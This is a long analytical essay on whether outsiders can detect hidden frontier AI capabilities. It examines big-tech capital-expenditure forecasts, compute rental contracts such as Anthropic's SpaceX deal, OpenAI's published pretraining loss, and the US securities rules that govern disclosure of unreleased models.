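| Share spent on AI servers | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Operations per second per dollar | 25 billion | 50 billion | 100 billion |
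| Share of top speed achieved in practice | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Share used for research and training | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| Share of that used for one run | 8% | 20% | 50% |

The middle values give a run of about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. All the low values together give 8.6 × 10^25, and all the high ones give 2.1 × 10^28, which is 240 times the low estimate.

The errors are unlikely to all point in the same direction. If they are independent, and each quantity has an 80% chance of lying between its low and high values, the run has about an 80% chance of falling between 3.5 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^27 operations, which is still a fifteenfold range. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the share used for one run, but an outsider who knew that share exactly would still face a sevenfold range.

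The last step is to convert operations into capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. We assume that each doubling of training compute adds between 2 and 6 points to this score. A fifteenfold range is about 3.9 doublings, so the uncertainty about the size of the run becomes an uncertainty of about 8 to 23 points in the score.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At the upper end, the uncertainty is as large as that 22-point difference. That uncertainty doesn't account for changes in training methods, and much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

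Changes in a forecast are easier to interpret than levels because many of the unknowns cancel out when comparing one company at two dates. Between January and July, the midpoint of Alphabet's forecast range rose 11%, from $180 billion to $200 billion. If Alphabet spends the extra money in the same proportions as the rest, its largest training run also grows by 11%. On the same assumptions, this adds between 0.3 and 0.9 points, too little for anyone to notice. A bigger effect would require Alphabet to direct the extra money towards one model, and the forecast doesn't show whether it will.

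### Gemini 4 Argon

A case from Google favours the method. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon model nonetheless scored above the trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company credited this to more computing and organisational investment.

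Outsiders could have predicted the extra computing from Alphabet's spending forecast. Its third-quarter figures imply that it spent about $24 billion on capital expenditure in the same quarter of 2025. Its January forecast for 2026 averaged about $45 billion a quarter, almost twice as much. Someone could have correctly predicted a stronger Gemini from that increase.

This success is limited, though, because Google named two causes without saying how much each contributed. Then in November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

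The same method is also poor at comparing companies. Amazon has the largest budget of the four, and its spending more than doubled, but its own models are not among the leading ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, are missing from the table because they rent much of their computing from companies in it. Amazon's forecast may be better evidence about Anthropic, its customer, than about Amazon. A rising budget is most informative for a company like Google, which builds both data centres and frontier models, but even Google serves outside customers and sells some of its chips.

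### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A harder test became possible in November 2026, when OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well they predict text after pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged with the same figure for every other token. A model that gave each correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39, so lower is better.

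OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The size of the speedup depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of roughly four to ten times.

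A sudden speed-up is surprising because researchers usually find that loss follows a scaling law:

**Loss** = E + A ÷ C^α

C is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use them. E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much effective compute removes about 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Loss should therefore fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows steadily.

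For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute that had been doubling every year would have to grow at least 128-fold (2⁷) a year.

Spending accelerated only modestly by comparison. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending grew by about 64% in 2025 and will grow by about 78% in 2026. Even a dramatic acceleration would not have pointed to OpenAI, which publishes no guidance and whose computing costs appear mainly in its contracts with suppliers.

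gw suggests a plausible reason why the two records look so different. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Around March 2026 it solved these problems, applied two years' worth of accumulated research, and used computing power it already had but hadn't been able to use well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a model from that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

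If gw is right, someone watching the spending would have wrongly expected pretraining to improve steadily during 2024 and 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The improvement then arrived all at once, with no matching jump in spending. It required the money, but its timing depended on when OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem.

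Raschka wishes that OpenAI had also plotted loss against training compute. Such a chart would show whether the 2026 models improved because they were bigger or because OpenAI had learned to train them more efficiently. Even a detailed spending record could not have revealed an improvement in training efficiency.

The measurements also used a small sample of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons with the earliest models. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This makes a pure measurement error less likely.

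### Loss and capability

Missing the break in loss would matter less if the break had little effect on the finished models' capabilities. METR, which published the analysis of OpenAI's loss, found no matching break in its own capability index or in Epoch AI's (Techkoll). Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason step by step. A model can get better at this while its loss hardly changes.

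Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, although their capability scores differed by 22 points.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, and Ivanov is not sure they do, about half of recent progress came from something other than better pretraining.

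The clearest break in capability came earlier, around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after that point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up. The fourth was based on a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

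The speed-up also reached different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. An industry-wide spending total could not have shown which company had changed its methods, or when.

Spending therefore seems to be better evidence that models will keep improving than that a breakthrough has occurred. OpenAI's chart was far more direct evidence of hidden capability because it included an unreleased internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

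### Strong models or strong demand

Even if spending is too uncertain a guide to computing power, it might reflect what managers have seen inside the company. Leaders who watched an internal model do a month of an engineer's work in a day would have good reason to order more chips at once. But they would also order more if customers were queuing for existing products, or if they feared that a rival would get the chips first.

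In public, executives mostly explain the spending by pointing to demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that customers who buy AI services also buy more ordinary computing. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, likewise found that the latest results from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon showed strong demand for AI. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence when presenting its results.

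This is only moderate evidence, because an executive excited about a secret model would probably still talk about customers. Investors want to hear about revenue, and rivals are listening.

The managers at least seem to believe what they are saying, since the spending is hurting their companies. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was $62 billion over the year to September, 70% less than a year before. Amazon's shares fell after its October results because spending overshadowed the growth of its cloud business (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). But a manager who is sure of customer demand will accept lower cash flow and a lower share price just as readily as one who has seen an extraordinary model.

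Comparing the companies is more helpful. Between January and July, Amazon raised its forecast by 10%, and the middle of the range rose by 11% at Alphabet and 10% at Meta. Microsoft's forecast rose more, but its January figure was Fitzgerald's estimate. Growing demand, more expensive parts or a general race for capacity would lead competitors to raise their budgets by nearly the same percentage, but a secret model at one company would not. All four may also have seen similar progress in their own labs, but then the hidden capability would be industry-wide, and the forecasts couldn't show who was ahead.

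An increase in guidance by one company alone would therefore be more informative, especially if that company's sales were not growing unusually fast. If demand were the cause, customers should be waiting for capacity and the price of rented computing should be rising. If an internal model were the cause, the company might buy chips while some of its existing chips stood idle, or take chips away from paying customers. The type of hardware it buys matters too, because a frontier training run usually needs very many chips with fast connections between them, whereas the chips that answer customers' questions can be spread over many smaller sites.

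Another test could use the dates when developers finished training their models, which they sometimes reveal long afterwards. With enough of these dates, an analyst could check whether companies tended to raise their guidance soon after their staff first used a strong model, and whether they did so more than competitors facing the same market. Each company updates its guidance only about four times a year, so collecting enough cases would take several years.

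## What computing contracts reveal

For developers that rent most of their computers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a rental contract is more specific evidence than a cloud company's capital expenditure. It can show which developer is getting the computers, when they arrive, how long the developer keeps them and sometimes which chips they contain. In the best-known example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month.

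### How the deals work

In the simplest kind of deal, an AI company pays a monthly fee to reserve computing capacity. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX work like this. After an initial period, either company can end them on 90 days' notice.

A take-or-pay contract is stricter, because the customer promises to spend a minimum amount whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic has such contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

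An AI company can also buy or lease chips and put them in a building that someone else runs. Anthropic has begun leasing chips this way, and the leases hardly show up in its capital expenditure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

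In an equity-linked deal, the supplier also invests in the customer. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity (Zinner). If Amazon reports paying an instalment, outsiders will know that Anthropic has reached the milestone for it.

### Where a contract leaves a trace

The first trace of a computing contract is often a press release, which tends to contain impressive numbers but few of the terms. Anthropic announced its SpaceX deal on May 6, 2026. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the announcement listed the site (Colossus 1, in Memphis), the power (more than 300 megawatts) and the number of chips (over 220,000), but not the price, duration or exit terms.

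A listed supplier also reports its remaining performance obligations, or backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Signing a large contract raises the backlog, and delivering the capacity lowers it. Amazon reported a backlog of roughly $578 billion for AWS on September 30. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that backlog.

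Backlog combines contracts from all of a supplier's customers, so an outsider has to guess who caused an increase. It also generally leaves out revenue from contracts that a customer can cancel without a large penalty. A deal like SpaceX's could therefore be worth tens of billions of dollars over its full term but add only a few months of fees to the backlog.

American companies must also report when a single customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, though they don't have to name it. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, published on October 22, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to "Customer B". That is about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. A reader who suspected that Customer B was Anthropic could have calculated that it was paying about a third more than the $1.25 billion a month in the original deal. Anthropic confirmed in its S-1 four days later that the companies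 had expanded the deal, and Bloomberg then reported that Customer B was Anthropic.

Companies sometimes attach the contracts themselves to a filing as exhibits, with parts blacked out. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its S-1, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the price of each pod of chips and the amounts of capacity that Amazon's funding depends on. These are some of the details an outsider would most want for estimating computing power. SEC rules allow a company to withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and considers them immaterial to investors.

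The smaller company in a deal often reveals more about it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings in *Adding it Up* and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Akamai, an internet company, named Anthropic because their contract is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year. Alphabet's contract with Anthropic is ten times as large per year but equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet refers to its partner as "a private company". This resembles the difference between Lithium Corporation and American Smelting in Alchian's study.

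### SpaceX's $1.25 billion a month

SpaceX published its S-1 on May 20, two weeks after Anthropic's press release. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX stated that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity was still being added. The payment covered capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

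*SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes a revised S-1 that put the number of chips at about 325,000. The final prospectus, dated June 12, added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. At the full rate, the payments would total about $44–46 billion over the term.

It was easy to combine these documents incorrectly. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, described the $1.25 billion as the price of Colossus 1 alone, with its 220,000 chips. On that reading, the price of one chip for one hour is:

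**$1.25 billion ÷ 220,000 chips ÷ 730 hours in a month = about $7.80**

A price of $7.80 an hour per chip would have been high. In 2025, specialist cloud companies typically charged about $2 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's H100, the chip used in the first phase of Colossus 1. Rents had probably risen by May 2026, since SpaceX told the SEC that frontier computing capacity was in short supply. Still, the high price suggested that Anthropic was getting more than the 220,000 chips it had announced. With the correct figure of 325,000 chips, the price falls to about $5.27 an hour.

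Estimating the number of chips from the rent would have been much less reliable. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, $1.25 billion a month would rent between 570,000 and 860,000 chips, roughly twice the true number or more.

Google's deal with SpaceX shows how much prices can vary. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose title uses Singapore dollars. The deal covers about 110,000 chips, and the full fee began in October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is about $11.46 per chip-hour, more than twice what Anthropic was paying the same supplier. Google may be getting newer chips, or SpaceX may have been able to charge more by the time they signed, so a high price per chip doesn't prove that a contract covers extra chips.

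The maximum value of Anthropic's deal then grew quickly. By the end of September it was $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which cites documents seen by Reuters. In its S-1 of October 26, Anthropic put the maximum at $120.5 billion and the monthly fee at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected would happen in December.

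Those figures still don't show how many chips Anthropic is renting. If the original 325,000 still cost $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic is paying another $1.85 billion for the new ones. That would rent about 480,000 chips at Anthropic's original price, but only about 220,000 at Google's.

SpaceX never filed the contract as an exhibit. When the SEC's staff asked why, its lawyers replied that the business was not "substantially dependent" on Anthropic, because other customers would easily take the capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. This is debatable, since $15 billion a year is about 80% of SpaceX's total 2025 revenue. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The 90-day clause therefore also helped SpaceX keep the contract private.

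### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

The table below combines minimum payments, maximum payments and announcements, so the sums should not be added together. Most of the Anthropic figures come from its S-1 and amendments, as reported by Sean, Zinner and Cape Fear Advisors. The Broadcom sum is from Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. The power figures for Amazon and Broadcom come from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, which lists earlier announcements, so they may not cover exactly the same capacity as the sums beside them.

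OpenAI's rows show deals as the companies announced them or the press reported them in 2025, and some may have changed since.

| Customer and supplier | Sum | Power | Dates | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic – Google, cloud | At least $121.3 billion | Not given | April 2026 to July 2033 | Binding minimum |
| Anthropic – Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | Binding minimum |
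| Anthropic – Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Not given | November 2026 to June 2033 | Binding minimum, except for undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic – Broadcom, leases | $161.2 billion | About 3.5 GW, announced with Google | From 2027 | Signed leases |
| Anthropic – SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Over 0.3 GW at Colossus 1 alone | May 2026 into 2029 | Cancellable on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
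| Anthropic – Google and others, more chips | $125–150 billion | Not given | 2028 to 2031 | Estimate that depends on delivery and pricing |
| OpenAI – Oracle | About $300 billion | 4.5 GW | About five years from 2027 | Reported contract |
| OpenAI – Microsoft | $250 billion | Not given | Not given | Announced purchase commitment |
| OpenAI – Broadcom | Not given | 10 GW | 2026 to 2029 | Announced plan |
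| OpenAI – AMD | Not given | 6 GW | From late 2026 | Announced, in stages |

Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments have varied widely. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total at $517 billion. On the day the S-1 came out, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542–567 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so readers had to add up the pieces. When it filled them in on November 2, the total was $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment on November 10 raised it slightly.

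An outsider who plotted these figures would see commitments grow by 74% in about two months. Anthropic signed new deals in that time, but much of the increase probably came from people counting different things.

Only part of the $895.4 billion is firm. The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, or 31%. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion, or 24%, is subject to termination rights or to conditions that must be met first, such as a supplier finding financing or a building. $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility.

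The best available total for OpenAI is $750 billion, which Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in September. Without a filing that separates minimums from options, it is hard to say whether OpenAI has committed to more than Anthropic.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

Critics object that circular financing inflates these totals. A supplier invests in an AI company, which uses the money to pay the supplier, and both can then report impressive numbers.

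Some of Anthropic's arrangements look like this. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash as rent for its equipment. Anthropic can't draw the notes as cash, and the 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and may provide up to $20 billion more. Smaller developers have similar deals. Reflection AI is paying SpaceX $150 million a month for computing, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, notes that Nvidia is on both sides of the trade.

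However, the amounts are too small to explain most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total. Broadcom, Google and Amazon have offered up to $77 billion in further financing, about 9% of that total. Circular money matters more in individual deals. For example, Broadcom's notes could cover about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in leases.

Defenders of these deals reply that somebody still has to build the hardware, and that a chip trains a model equally well no matter who paid for it. This is a good answer for computers that already exist. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion more than covered its computing and infrastructure costs of $9.9 billion.

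The reply is weaker for computers that haven't been built yet, which make up most of the total. Suppliers often have to borrow to build them, using Anthropic's promise to pay as security. Forkast puts the debt for Anthropic's leased chips at $71 billion, with Broadcom guaranteeing part of their value. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If they did, lenders might lose confidence and some of the hardware might never be built. Anthropic warned investors in November that suppliers might delay, reprice or reduce its capacity if they couldn't get financing.

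Adding up contracts across the industry can also count the same chips more than once. Google rents chips from SpaceX and rents out computing to Anthropic. If Google uses some of SpaceX's chips to serve Anthropic, those chips appear in both contracts, and again in SpaceX's purchases from Nvidia.

### What the contracts show about models

Contracts are good evidence of how quickly a developer plans to grow. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, mostly for computing. That is nearly double its third-quarter costs, which come to about $39 billion at a yearly rate. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a pessimistic forecast of demand, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if growth is slower than expected (EconoTimes). The commitments therefore probably understate what its managers expect, and actual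 spending could be higher.

Power is usually a better measure of scale than money because the price of capacity varies between deals. Anthropic is paying $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts in Norway, equipped with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Forkast), or about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt. If each of the 325,000 chips in the original SpaceX deal used as much power as a chip at Colossus 1, that deal cost about $34 billion a year per gigawatt. The newer chips at Colossus II probably use more power, which would lower the figure, but SpaceX's capacity would still cost more than twice as much as the capacity in Norway. Anthropic told investors that short-term computing costs it "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity.

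The SpaceX deal is also a fair test of whether an urgent computing order is evidence of a hidden model. In May, Anthropic ordered capacity that it needed within weeks, and it paid a high price. Anyone who inferred from the order that Anthropic had an unusually strong model would have been right, because its staff had been using Mythos since February. It launched a public model of the same class in June.

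But demand for existing products explains the order just as well. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, according to Smalera. The Information reports that demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools surprised the company. The likelihood ratio was therefore probably not much above 1.

Contracts rarely show what the buyer does with the computers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini describes software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud provider. A contract for a particular chip therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic will use it to train models or to answer customers' questions.

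SpaceX's S-1 is an exception. In the passage about Anthropic, SpaceX also mentioned that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, but it did not say whether the training was going well.

The deal is also some evidence against a hidden breakthrough in SpaceX's own models. SpaceX described the arrangement as a way to make money from unused capacity, and according to Anthropic's announcement, it covered all of Colossus 1. A developer that needed every available chip for a promising model would be unlikely to rent out a whole site to a competitor. The evidence is only modest because SpaceX was also building much more capacity at Colossus II, where Musk wanted over a million chips running by the end of the year.

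### A delay that contracts could not show

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. A rival or government would want to know about such a delay. Anthropic has published more about its contracts than any other independent developer, but it is hard to think of a contract signal that could have revealed the delay.

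A six-week delay would hardly change Anthropic's payments. The company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their computers. It can't give SpaceX notice before January, and the 90-day notice period is longer than the delay. It could also use the spare chips to serve customers or run experiments.

Even if Anthropic had saved all the money, the effect would have been small. Its computing and infrastructure cost about $760 million a week in the third quarter. If the pretraining run would have used a tenth of that, a six-week delay would have saved about $455 million, less than 5% of the quarterly bill. Outsiders would not have noticed the saving, because the bill had just risen by 77% in a single quarter.

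Microsoft's capacity was due to start in November, and Anthropic expected the last of SpaceX's capacity in December. An outsider might reasonably have predicted from these contract dates that a large training run would happen around the end of the year, when Anthropic had in fact decided to wait.

A pause of a year or more might show up in computing contracts, for example if Anthropic cancelled the SpaceX agreements and didn't replace the capacity. A cancellation alone would be weak evidence of a pause, because Anthropic already plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term computing. Cancelling would also be an expensive response to a brief pause. Before the deal more than doubled in size, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that moving off SpaceX's computers in an emergency would cost $3–5 billion.

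## What securities filings must say and may leave out

US securities law has no general rule that a company must tell investors everything important, and a company can often keep a major discovery to itself for months. Shareholders would surely have liked to know that Anthropic had delayed a training run, which its contracts could not have shown, but the law did not automatically entitle them to that news.

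In November 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found an extraordinarily rich deposit of copper and zinc. It kept the find quiet for five months while it bought the surrounding land. Some of its executives and staff bought shares in the meantime, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that those who knew about the find had broken the law. But the court accepted that the company had a good business reason to delay the announcement.

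An unreleased AI model is a similar kind of secret, since it is good news the company would rather announce later. Whether the company may wait depends on how important the news is, what the company has already told investors, and whether it is selling shares to the public.

### How likely and how large

Most disclosure rules cover only material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The Court said that whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

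Suppose a company with $10 billion of annual revenue has a model that would bring in another $10 billion if released. If its managers see a 60% chance of releasing the model, the expected gain is $6 billion. Even a 5% chance gives an expected gain of $500 million. That is 5% of revenue, a level accountants often use as a rough starting point for materiality. The model is therefore material unless the company is almost certain never to release it.

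The company may still not have to mention it. The Court also held in *Basic* that silence is misleading only if the company has a duty to speak, and that duty has to come from some other rule.

### Silence, half-truths and denials

The main rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5. Part (b), which Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* quotes, prohibits false statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission would make what the company did say misleading to investors.

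In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the investor Moab argued that Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, had a duty to warn shareholders how upcoming international limits on high-sulphur shipping fuel would affect its business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even when another regulation required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over half-truths, which the Court defined as statements that give "the truth only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, 2024, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*). The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

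An AI company that never mentions its internal model makes a pure omission. It would be telling a half-truth if it told investors that its growth depended on finding a way to improve its current model, but left out that it had already built a far better one. It could safely describe a product as its best "generally available" model, which is true however good the hidden one is. Companies use such qualifiers so routinely that they are hardly evidence of a hidden model.

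Denials are riskier for a company than silence. Basic Inc. publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger announcement sued because they had missed the higher price. The Supreme Court noted that Basic could have answered "no comment", which generally counts as silence.

The Court also recognised that if a company denies every false rumour and answers "no comment" to every true one, investors will learn to read "no comment" as a yes. So a "no comment" about a rumoured model is informative only if the company usually denies false rumours. A flat denial from a listed company deserves more weight, since a false one could be fraud.

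Warnings about future risks can be half-truths too. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, had already warned investors that such problems could occur. In its next two quarterly reports, it told them that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. Lawyers now have good reason to tell a company to add a sentence to its filings when a risk it has warned about starts to come true.

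### Stricter rules for a company selling shares

A company that registers shares for sale to the public must make specific disclosures in its S-1. Two parts of the SEC's Regulation S-K could require it to disclose a hidden model. Item 101 covers the business, including, where material, the state of efforts to develop new products. Item 303 covers known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely to have a material favorable or unfavorable impact" on revenue or income, as quoted in Katten's *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5*. So a company can't leave out a trend just because it is favorable.

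Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. Pure omissions count, unlike under Rule 10b-5(b). Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and underwriting banks, but not the company, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

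Section 11 gives a company much more reason to disclose a dangerous hidden model than a profitable one, because it protects people who bought shares and lost money. If someone buys a share for $100 and the company then reveals an extraordinary model that lifts the price to $150, the buyer has no loss to claim. People who sold before the news missed the gain, but Section 11 doesn't cover them. If the company instead reveals that its best model is too dangerous to release and the price falls to $60, the buyer may have a claim for $40.

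A 1995 law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements that turn out wrong, provided the statements come with meaningful warnings or the company did not know they were false. The law does not protect statements made in initial public offerings, where a company has to rely on a weaker doctrine, developed by judges, that clear warnings can make a forecast harmless. A listed company can therefore predict on an earnings call, at fairly low legal risk, that its next model will transform the business, while a company writing its first prospectus has good reason to leave the prediction out.

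### A company that says nothing

The table applies these rules to the company with $10 billion of revenue and a model that would double that revenue. It gives the likely legal position in four situations, but a court would look at many more details.

| What the company does | Private company | Company in registration | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet and has no plan to release the model | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
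| Keeps quiet but expects to release it within a year | Lawful, if nothing it tells investors is misleading | Probably unlawful if the registration takes effect without the news | Lawful until the next quarterly or annual report, then doubtful |
| Knowingly denies having the model | Fraud, if investors trade on the denial | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Buys its own shares without telling the sellers | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

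The release plan matters because Item 303 concerns effects on the company's finances. A model that will go on sale in three months is reasonably likely to change revenue, but one that the company plans to keep for its own researchers may not be, even if it is the most capable system in the world. The rules are therefore weakest for highly capable models kept for internal use, which are the ones rivals and governments would most like to know about.

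Even when a company has to disclose something, it probably doesn't have to describe the model. A sentence such as "we expect new products to increase our revenue substantially next year" might be enough. Investors would then learn that good news was coming but not whether it was a better model, a lower price or a large new customer.

Private companies have the most freedom to withhold information, although Rule 10b-5 still applies when they sell or buy shares. Buying is riskier than selling when the undisclosed news is good. In 2011 the SEC accused Stiefel Laboratories, a private skincare company, of paying employees too little for their shares while hiding from them that outside investors had valued the company much higher. The employees got roughly $13,000 to $16,500 a share, and GlaxoSmithKline later bought the company for about $68,000 a share.

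If a listed company's managers know of an extraordinary model, the company should stop buying back its shares until the news is public, unless it had already committed to a fixed schedule of purchases. An unexplained halt could therefore be a sign of such a model. But companies also stop buybacks when they run short of cash, and AI spending has used up a great deal of it.

Private investors can't sue a listed company under Rule 10b-5(b) for leaving a trend it was required to disclose out of its quarterly report, unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Powell (2024) points out in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* that the SEC can still act. Under a separate Nasdaq rule, listed companies should publish material news promptly, but they may delay if publication would harm the business and they can keep the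 news confidential. Both conditions hold for most unreleased models.

Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, stops listed companies from giving material information only to favoured investors. A company that deliberately gives such information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders must publish it at the same time, and one that does so by accident must publish it promptly. Sharing information with customers who test a model under a confidentiality agreement doesn't trigger the rule, and the rule doesn't cover private companies. Nor does it require a company to publish information that it hasn't given to any investor or analyst.

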